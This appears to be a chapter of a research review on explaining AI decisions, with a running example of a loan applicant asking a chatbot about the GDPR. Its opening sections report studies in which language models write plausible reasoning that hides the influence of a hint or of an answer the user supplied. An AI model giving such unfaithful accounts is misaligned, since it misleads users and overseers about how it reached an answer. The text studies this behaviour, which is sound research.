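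An example in *CRoS* (2026) shows how a model's explanation can leave out the influence of a hint. Seven versions of a model had to continue a number sequence. All of them correctly answered 1 without a hint, but switched to 0 when a hint suggested it. Versions trained in the usual ways tended to produce a plausible derivation of 0. The version trained with the paper's new method was also wrong, but readers could see why, because it wrote that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer".

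Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports on eleven models that received hints in the form of puzzles. Unless told to conceal it, the models tended to write out how they decoded a hint, even when they could have decoded it silently. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue reaches the model, so no single percentage covers all cases.

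An account that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may still describe steps the model used. The applicant can't tell from the text whether it does, but they can run the hint test themselves. If they typed "surely the bank has to explain this?", they can open new chats and ask the question neutrally, then with the opposite slant. Because answers vary by chance, they need to try each version several times. If the answer changes with the slant, it is poor evidence about the law, even if the reasoning looks sound.

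### Flaws that readers miss

Most people won't examine a trace as thoroughly as a computer would. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 participants one case each: a picture, a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and written reasoning for it. In most cases the researchers had damaged the reasoning.

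| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Necessary step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 3.38 |

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report a flaw. Among those who saw damaged reasoning, average agreement was 4.08 for people who missed the flaw and 3.30 for people who noticed it. This is only a correlation. Agreement may make people read less closely, or noticing a flaw may make them agree less.

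Fewer participants reported an error when the reasoning used confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely" (40.5%, compared with 47% for the original wording). Participants' agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed.

Missing steps are also the most common fault in practice. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning that six current models produced. The chatbot's argument about the GDPR leaves out that the right covers only fully automated decisions, so its conclusion may not hold if a loan officer took part. An applicant hoping for an explanation could easily miss this omission.

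A second model can help find such gaps, but how much it helps depends on its instructions. One model told to look for omissions found 90% of them, but it also wrongly flagged half of the arguments that had none.

### References and whether people open them

Links are more promising than written reasoning because they can lead to evidence that the model didn't generate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, since saved conversations don't always preserve the links that users saw.

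In 28.7% of these exchanges, the user's next message asked for support or disputed the answer. A user who asks the chatbot "are you sure?" gets a reply from the same model that made the claim, so the reply is not an independent check.

When links are available, people seldom open them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. A study of 12 students using chatbots from mid-2025 can't establish precise rates for everyone. But these students were explicitly told to evaluate accuracy, so people without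 that task may well check less.

To check a link, the applicant has to confirm that the page exists, that it contains the claim, that it is a good source, and that the claim fits their own case. A link to the text of the GDPR would pass the first three tests, and the applicant would find the missing condition at the fourth if they read far enough.

Even experts can find support in a source for an answer that is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin diseases. They then saw answers from a system called CORA, with sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

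Their judgments of the sources were useful evidence. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not. But the same judgments went with very different reactions to good and bad advice:

| Physician's reaction | Saw support in a source | Saw no support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own answer wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
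| Own answer right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. This does not prove that the sources changed anyone's mind, because the physicians decided for themselves what counted as support, and those already convinced by the wrong answer may have read the sources more generously.

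### Stated confidence

The developer could have obtained the chatbot's 90% by asking the model to state a number, by generating many answers and measuring how often they agree, or by using the probabilities of the words. Word probabilities come most directly from the model's calculation, but they measure uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. If "must" and "has to" fit a sentence equally well, the model may give each a probability of 50% even though they mean the same thing.

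Only a record of past answers can show whether the confidence numbers are calibrated, as with the bank's risk figures. Users also disagree about what the numbers mean. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

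Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Half the answers were wrong, and some of the errors were serious, such as recommending five times the usual starting dose. The confidence labels were unrelated to whether the answers were right. People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence label at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those with a low-confidence label. Ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the labels affected people's judgment about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small, and the labels no longer affected trust once people learned the correct answer.

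A single uncertainty figure for a whole answer also doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, the second saw one figure for the whole answer, the third saw a figure for each supporting or opposing argument, and the fourth saw doubtful words highlighted in red. Everyone could open links or search the web.

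| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the chatbot | Final answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting words increased agreement with the chatbot, perhaps because the many words without highlights looked safe. Participants opened links on 32% of questions when they saw uncertainty figures for each argument, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these figures let people assess reliability without outside sources. That would be an advantage if the figures were good, but language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and the researchers deliberately kept such cases in the study.

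### Giving up "I don't know"

When the reasoning, links and confidence figure don't show whether an answer is right, it is sensible for the user to conclude that they don't know. People seem much less willing to do so once a chatbot has given an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI model would nearly always be wrong. In some experiments, half of the participants stood to gain 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one.

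| Experiment | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
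| 4: advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, without money at stake, access to AI lowered the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Putting money at stake made people ask for advice slightly less often and answer more accurately. It restored little of their willingness to decline to answer, even though a guess earned money on average only if it was more likely right than wrong.

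The researchers picked questions on which the advice would fail, so these figures don't measure how much harm chatbots do overall. Following an adviser that is usually right makes sense, and the participants had no reason to expect this one to be so bad on films. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which were frequently right on most of the questions, though all three failed on the hardest. Still, a loan applicant with an unusual legal question is in much the same position as the participants, because nothing in a fluent answer shows that the model has little basis for it.

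### Reading the model's internal signals

So far, the user has only had text to work with. Researchers with access to the model can also read its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a text. Unlike the weights, activations change with each question, and they may contain traces of what influenced an answer.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's research in which a user gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an answer and the model produced a plausible derivation that led to it. This was visible in a map of the model's internal signals but not in its text. A method that takes less compute is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise something from activations. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes have matched a second language model that read the whole trace at predicting whether a model used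 a hint. The probes did better when researchers applied them after the model had finished its reasoning.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how much such tools add to what an auditor could learn just by asking the model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed its own hidden decision tree, which used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third learned no explanations.

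An auditor, itself a language model, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In most runs it also received one kind of extra information. The possible benefit of an internal tool has a limit, which Zhong and colleagues prove:

0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here Acc\* is the best accuracy achievable with the information in brackets. *D* is the set of example decisions, *V* is the model's explanation and *W* is the tool's output. *I* is the mutual information between the tool's output and the model's decision *Y* on a new case *X*, given everything else the auditor knows. If the tool only repeats what the auditor could learn from the examples and the explanation, *I* is zero and the tool does not improve accuracy. If *I* is 0.02 on the natural-logarithm scale, about 3% of the information in a coin toss, the tool can raise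 Acc\* by at most 10 percentage points.

The table gives the auditor's accuracy in predicting the models' decisions:

| Extra information | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
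| Labelled internal features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is a refined way of working backwards from a decision to the inputs that influenced it. To produce the labelled features, a second network splits activations into patterns, and another program describes the patterns in words. Circuit tracing maps how such patterns influence each other.

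True explanations were more useful than any internal tool, but false ones were slightly worse than having no explanation. An auditor who has only the explanation doesn't know whether it is true. The gradient-based methods gave a small, steady improvement in all three cases because they identified the facts that affected the decision. The other tools mostly detected which facts were present, whether or not the rule used them.

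Relevance patching, the best internal tool, had little advantage over a well-chosen method without internal access. A simple program that was given only the ten decisions and the fact that the hidden rules were decision trees predicted about as well, with 78.5% correct for the models with false explanations. The form of a real chatbot's rules isn't known in advance. Zhong and colleagues also expect real audits to be more difficult because chatbots are far larger than these models and their influences are harder to list than ten named facts.

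For now, someone using a chatbot over the internet can't read its activations. The company or an auditor would have to read them and pass on the result, perhaps as a warning that the answer depended heavily on the user's own opinion. The user would also need to know how often such warnings have been right.

### Language models built to be readable

Some researchers are trying to design language models that people can understand from the start. One approach extends the concept bottleneck from images to text, so that the model predicts each word from named concepts such as a topic or a tone. Another forces nearly all of a network's weights to zero during training, which leaves few enough connections for a person to trace. Researchers at OpenAI have done this with small models and worked out, for example, how one closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark.

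The problems of grey-box models also arise here. Concept values can leak other information, and a list of named concepts short enough to read may be too short to cover everything people ask a chatbot. An answer of 200 words also involves at least 200 predictions, each with its own concept values, and the applicant would have to work out which of them mattered. If they managed it, they might learn that the model wrote "yes" because of concepts for data protection and consumer rights. To find out whether the bank has to explain its refusal, they would still have to read the regulation and check whether a loan officer took part in the decision.

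## Whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones

A loan officer, doctor or fraud analyst who receives a prediction has to decide whether to accept it. Developers often add explanations, hoping they will help people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. Experiments can test whether explanations do help, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenters measure.

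### Higher accuracy, worse judgement

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, people accept 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With explanations, those figures rise to 95% and 85%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 68 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
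| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 3 |
| Right decisions | 76 | 79 |

Users caught 8 of the 20 errors without explanations and only 3 with them. Their score still rose from 76 to 79, because they accepted more of the model's advice, both right and wrong, and the model is usually right. The vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that explanations make users more accurate, even though someone who accepted all the advice without looking at it would have scored 80.

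A simple measure of judgement is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice. It falls from 25 percentage points to 10. Some of that fall is inevitable when people accept nearly everything, so psychologists often use a measure that allows for this:

*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In this example *d*′ falls from 0.78 to 0.61, so people became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

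If the model were right about only 50 of the 100 cases, the same change in behaviour would lower the score from 62.5 to 55. With these acceptance rates, explanations raise the score only if the model is right more than 71% of the time.

People's score equals the model's score, plus the errors they catch, minus the right answers they reject. With a model that scores 80, people score 80 + 8 − 12 = 76 without explanations and 80 + 3 − 4 = 79 with them. In a yes-or-no task, people therefore beat the model only if more than half of their rejections are right. Complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone, also requires people to beat their own unaided score.

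These counts can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, since a person who accepts a right answer may have held it already. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) also uses the person's answer before the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Suppose people never abandon an answer that the model shares. It follows from the definitions that they outperform the model if they keep right answers against wrong advice more often than they keep wrong answers against right advice. In data from seven clinical cases, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger model can discourage people from making corrections that would improve on its answers.

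Researchers also define "appropriate reliance" in different ways. Some count any correct final decision as appropriate reliance, and by that definition the explanations in the example increased it.

People can be wrong about whether an explanation helped them, so researchers also need to measure how well they do. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire about how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The researchers tested it with 200 users of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how well people predicted its output. When the researchers made the program more random, people predicted its output less well but didn't notice that it had become less predictable.

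### The average over 33 studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between given answers. People who received advice with explanations did better than people who received no advice by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), which would move an average participant up to about the 70th percentile. Nearly all of this benefit came from the advice rather than the explanations. People who received explained advice did only 0.09 standard deviations better (0.01 to 0.16) than people who received advice without explanations, which would move an average participant to the 54th percentile.

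Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from dropping participants afterwards, and the weaker studies reported larger gains:

| Studies comparing explained with unexplained advice | Average gain (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
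| Feature attribution | 0.11 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 |

The gain of 0.05 in the low-risk studies is not statistically significant. The three types of explanation do not differ reliably either, but there is little evidence on two of them. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately harmful or moderately useful.

An earlier synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence...* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found no effect of explanations beyond that of the predictions alone. Haag notes that it covered only nine articles and that its estimate was similarly small.

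Haag measures accuracy, so the average gain could come from people catching more errors or, as in the invented case, from accepting more advice. The analysis also excludes numerical estimates and experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations. Most of the studies used post hoc explanations of black boxes, so they can't show whether people judge predictions better when they can read the model itself.

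### Apartment prices with a clear or hidden model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) compared readable and hidden models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, they asked people to estimate the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. One version of the model used two inputs, number of bathrooms and floor area, and the other used eight, including distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its output. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour should come from how the researchers presented the model.

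In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. Those who had a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than even people who saw no weights.

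Being able to predict the model's output didn't improve people's use of it. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model. Participants with a model did better than those without one but worse than the model itself, so following its predictions more closely would have helped them.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Both versions of the model add $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they price a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the weights had the information to spot this mistake, but they stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not see them. People who saw the weights also made worse estimates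 for the two-bathroom apartment, which had a known sale price, and people without any model made the best ones.

The later experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the weights correct large errors less? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | No |
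| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's output | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Someone studying figures like $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot may not notice that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom home. In their account, people who had already priced the apartment themselves had examined it carefully, and the warning led others to do the same. This explanation fits all four experiments, although the researchers didn't measure attention directly.

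The third experiment also used a measure called weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice is 0 if a person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its prediction. It was about the same for a two-input model whose workings were visible and an eight-input model whose workings were hidden.

The experiments tested only one kind of model, on one task, with people who don't price apartments professionally. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments after seeing from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. So reading the model helped people who had time to study its rule, much as the asthma graph helped the pneumonia researchers, but it didn't help people who were judging one apartment after another.

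### Explanations compared with a confidence figure

Many earlier experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight of them and found that in every one the model alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the model alone 87%, and people with the model 75%. When the model is that much stronger, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their score, whether or not it helps them spot errors.

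Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which people and the model were about equally good. Participants either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. Each condition had about 100 participants. Those judging reviews could earn an extra bonus only by scoring above 90%, so copying the model wasn't enough to get it.

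One group saw the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words LIME had marked as most influential. The LSAT explanations came from a preparation book or from the researchers, because no program could write reasonable ones at the time.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining that answer. On all three tasks, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations did not measurably improve the results.

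On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the answer was right and lower it when the answer was wrong, which the overall scores don't show. On book reviews, however, people who saw such explanations did about 5% better when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be wary of the model because most of its errors there were obvious to a human reader.

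They also tried to reduce overreliance by showing reasons for the second-best answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in these cases, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve. Once they doubted the model, they still had to work out the right answer themselves. Replacing the automatic highlights on the reviews with the phrase a person judged most telling also made no significant difference to accuracy, although more people said the help was useful.

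### Fraud analysts

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested explanations on professional fraud analysts. A large online retailer uses a random forest to score each card payment for fraud. It automatically approves payments with low scores and declines those with high scores, and analysts review most of the rest. Three of these analysts judged past transactions, 500 under each of seven conditions. They could approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. In some conditions they saw the six inputs ranked highest by one of three explanation methods (SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter). In two others they saw fake explanations, made of random inputs or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

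The researchers measured errors in money. Under their assumptions, a legitimate $100 sale is worth $400 to the shop, including the customer's future purchases. Blocking it costs $80 on average, because many customers pay another way and come back. Letting a $100 fraud through costs $300. Their main measure was the loss from errors as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy |
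| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Plus fraud score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Plus score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Plus score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| Plus score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Plus score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| Plus score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The score made analysts faster, partly because they passed on fewer cases, and each passed case counts as ten extra minutes. None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost or the accuracy, and overall they slowed the analysts down. Real explanations did no better than fake ones, even though the analysts rated the fake ones as much poorer information. With real explanations, the analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions, up from 24% with the score alone.

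Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent. Approving every transaction would have been about 85% accurate, which is higher than any accuracy in the table, but it would have missed every fraud.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, had results more favourable to explanations. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. But half of the transactions were fraudulent, which may have misled analysts who were used to far fewer. The analysts also couldn't pass on difficult cases, and the researchers counted all errors equally.

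The later design is closer to the real job, but it used only three analysts, and they worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the fake ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore the explanations. That would explain why they were slower with SHAP than with random inputs, and it makes the ranking of the methods unreliable.

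### Puzzles and logic questions in 2026

Most of these explanations were lists of inputs or highlighted words. Language models can now write explanations in ordinary sentences. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such explanations with students.

The first used visual puzzles with one panel of a pattern missing. The 27 participants answered, saw the model's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. They could change their answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the model's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their average confidence barely changed after they saw the model's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

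In the second experiment, 100 people solved ten similar puzzles each, and the model was wrong on four. The groups with written explanations and with probabilities for each possible answer differed most in how they handled the wrong answers:

- People with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the right answers and corrected 16.2% of the wrong ones.
- People with probabilities accepted 75.8% of the right answers and corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones.

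With 20 people in each group, the correction rates amount to 13 and 30 corrected answers out of 80. The test across all four kinds of advice gave *p* = 0.055, just short of statistical significance. The difference may also have little to do with the format, because the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities came from a network trained on such puzzles. Overall accuracy was similar for all four kinds of advice, between 53.5% and 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for people working alone.

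The third experiment produced the most favorable result for explanations in this group of studies. Eighty students each answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got four wrong.

| Shown with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
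| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People shown the model's own explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they were not simply trusting the model more. They still missed more than half of its errors, but their accuracy exceeded the model's 60%. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether they also did better than they would have alone.

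The expert explanations came from a study by Bansal and colleagues, in which adding them to a confidence figure had not helped. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are written arguments, while readers of a puzzle explanation have to translate the words back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. But the models, tasks and explanations all changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which change mattered. Each LSAT group had only 20 people, all answering the same ten questions, so the result needs to be repeated in a larger study.

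### Agreement between photographs and specifications

A larger experiment found an effect much more like the one in the invented case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict based on each car's photographs and specifications together. Some participants also saw its separate verdicts based on each, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. Three car experts judged which prices were reasonable, and the researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

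| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Plus explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Plus both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points, which was statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test. People's scores in this experiment had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, so Haag's average gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be about 1 point here.

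However, people became no better at telling right advice from wrong. Between the first and last rows, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice rose only from about 12 to 13 percentage points. Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice. Across the whole experiment, people rejected 30.5% of the advice, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

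Showing the separate verdicts affected participants' decisions only when the verdicts agreed. In those cases, participants accepted 80% of the right advice, up from 71%, but rejected only 25% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%. The researchers had arranged for the overall verdict to be right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence of correctness. The separate verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a real system, the separate verdicts might disagree more often when the overall verdict is wrong, and people who learned this from experience might treat disagreement as a warning.

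### Objections to laboratory tasks

Researchers have good reasons to doubt that these experiments' results hold in a bank or hospital. One is that many studies ask people to guess a model's output, which hardly anyone has to do at work. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which success at this task didn't predict whether explanations helped with real decisions. In the apartment study, too, the people who guessed the model's output best were no better at correcting its errors.

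Participants in these studies are often students or online workers. Unlike a layperson, a specialist might notice that an explanation relies on an implausible input. But specialists may also need explanations less, because they already know what to look for. This would be true of the fraud analysts if Amarasinghe and colleagues are right that the analysts and the model relied on the same signals.

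Another problem is that the car buyers made only 16 decisions and never learned which were right, while a doctor may use the same system for years and find out what happened to many patients. Haag excluded studies that gave people explanations only after a decision so they could learn for the next one. Explanations might be more useful for that kind of learning.

Models also make errors far more often in some experiments than in a good commercial product. When a model is wrong four times in ten, people have many chances to notice an error. If it were wrong once in a hundred cases, they might stop checking its predictions, and an experiment with ten questions couldn't detect this.

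Some of these objections count against explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that simplified tests can make explanations look better than they are, and their own more realistic test found no benefit where the simpler one had. They also criticise an often-cited study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations. The researchers compared the anaesthetists' assisted predictions only with their unaided judgement, so the improvement may have come entirely from the model's predictions.

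Schuff and colleagues cite another favourable result, from a study of share prices in which explanations helped people estimate whether a model's outputs were right. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which lists of important inputs led people to adopt more right advice without adopting more wrong advice. Taken with the LSAT result, these suggest that the small average gain combines the effects of some explanations that help and others that do harm. Haag's figures partly fit this, since results varied between studies by more than chance would produce. However, a handful of comparisons accounted for most of that variation.

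### What an explanation could be worth

An explanation can fail because it contains nothing useful or because people don't use what it contains. An experiment that measures only their decisions can't separate the two. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes to treat an explanation as information and to value it by the improvement it allows on a specified decision. It defines three values:

1. The theoretical value is an upper limit on how well anyone could do with the explanation.
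2. The human-complementary value is the part of that potential that people's decisions don't already capture.
3. The behavioural value is the change in people's results when they actually receive the explanation.

In the invented case, the behavioural value is 79 − 76 = 3 right decisions per 100. If an ideal user of the same explanations could get 90 right, people would be missing most of the benefit, and a clearer display or some training might help. If an ideal user could get only 80 right, by accepting every prediction, redesigning the display would be a waste of time.

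The apartment experiments look like the first situation. The weights showed that the model overvalued bathrooms, but people who saw the weights didn't use this information until something made them look at the apartment. The fraud experiment may be closer to the second, because the explanations perhaps pointed to evidence that the analysts would have checked anyway. Mishra and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the car explanations, which described how the model reached its verdict but added no new evidence about the car. Some researchers conclude that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person check the answer independently, and this was easier to do for a written LSAT argument than for a used-car price.

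## Explanations that let a person check the answer itself

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the answer is correct. Most explanations describe how the model reached its prediction, and a person can fully understand that without learning whether the prediction is right.

On this view, an explanation for a single decision doesn't have to be faithful. Fok and Weld point out that people often answer by intuition and work out the argument afterwards. The argument misrepresents how they got the answer, but if it is sound, anyone can use it to confirm the answer.

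### Hard to find, easy to check

In computer science, a certificate is information that lets someone confirm an answer quickly. Take the problem of colouring the dots in a network with three colours so that no two connected dots match. The time needed to find a valid colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

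Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze. If a model claims that the maze has a way out but gives no explanation, a person must either trust the model or solve the maze. If the model highlights a path, the person can confirm the claim by following the path to the exit and seeing that it crosses no walls. The check can't disprove the claim, because another way out may exist even if the highlighted path crosses a wall.

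Now suppose a person can always tell whether the model's answer is right, and solves the case alone when it isn't. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases and the person in a share *h*, and the person does equally well on the cases the model gets wrong, together they are right in a share

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes is right only 10% of the time. Even a model this bad is useful if people can recognise its errors, because a person who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with its help.

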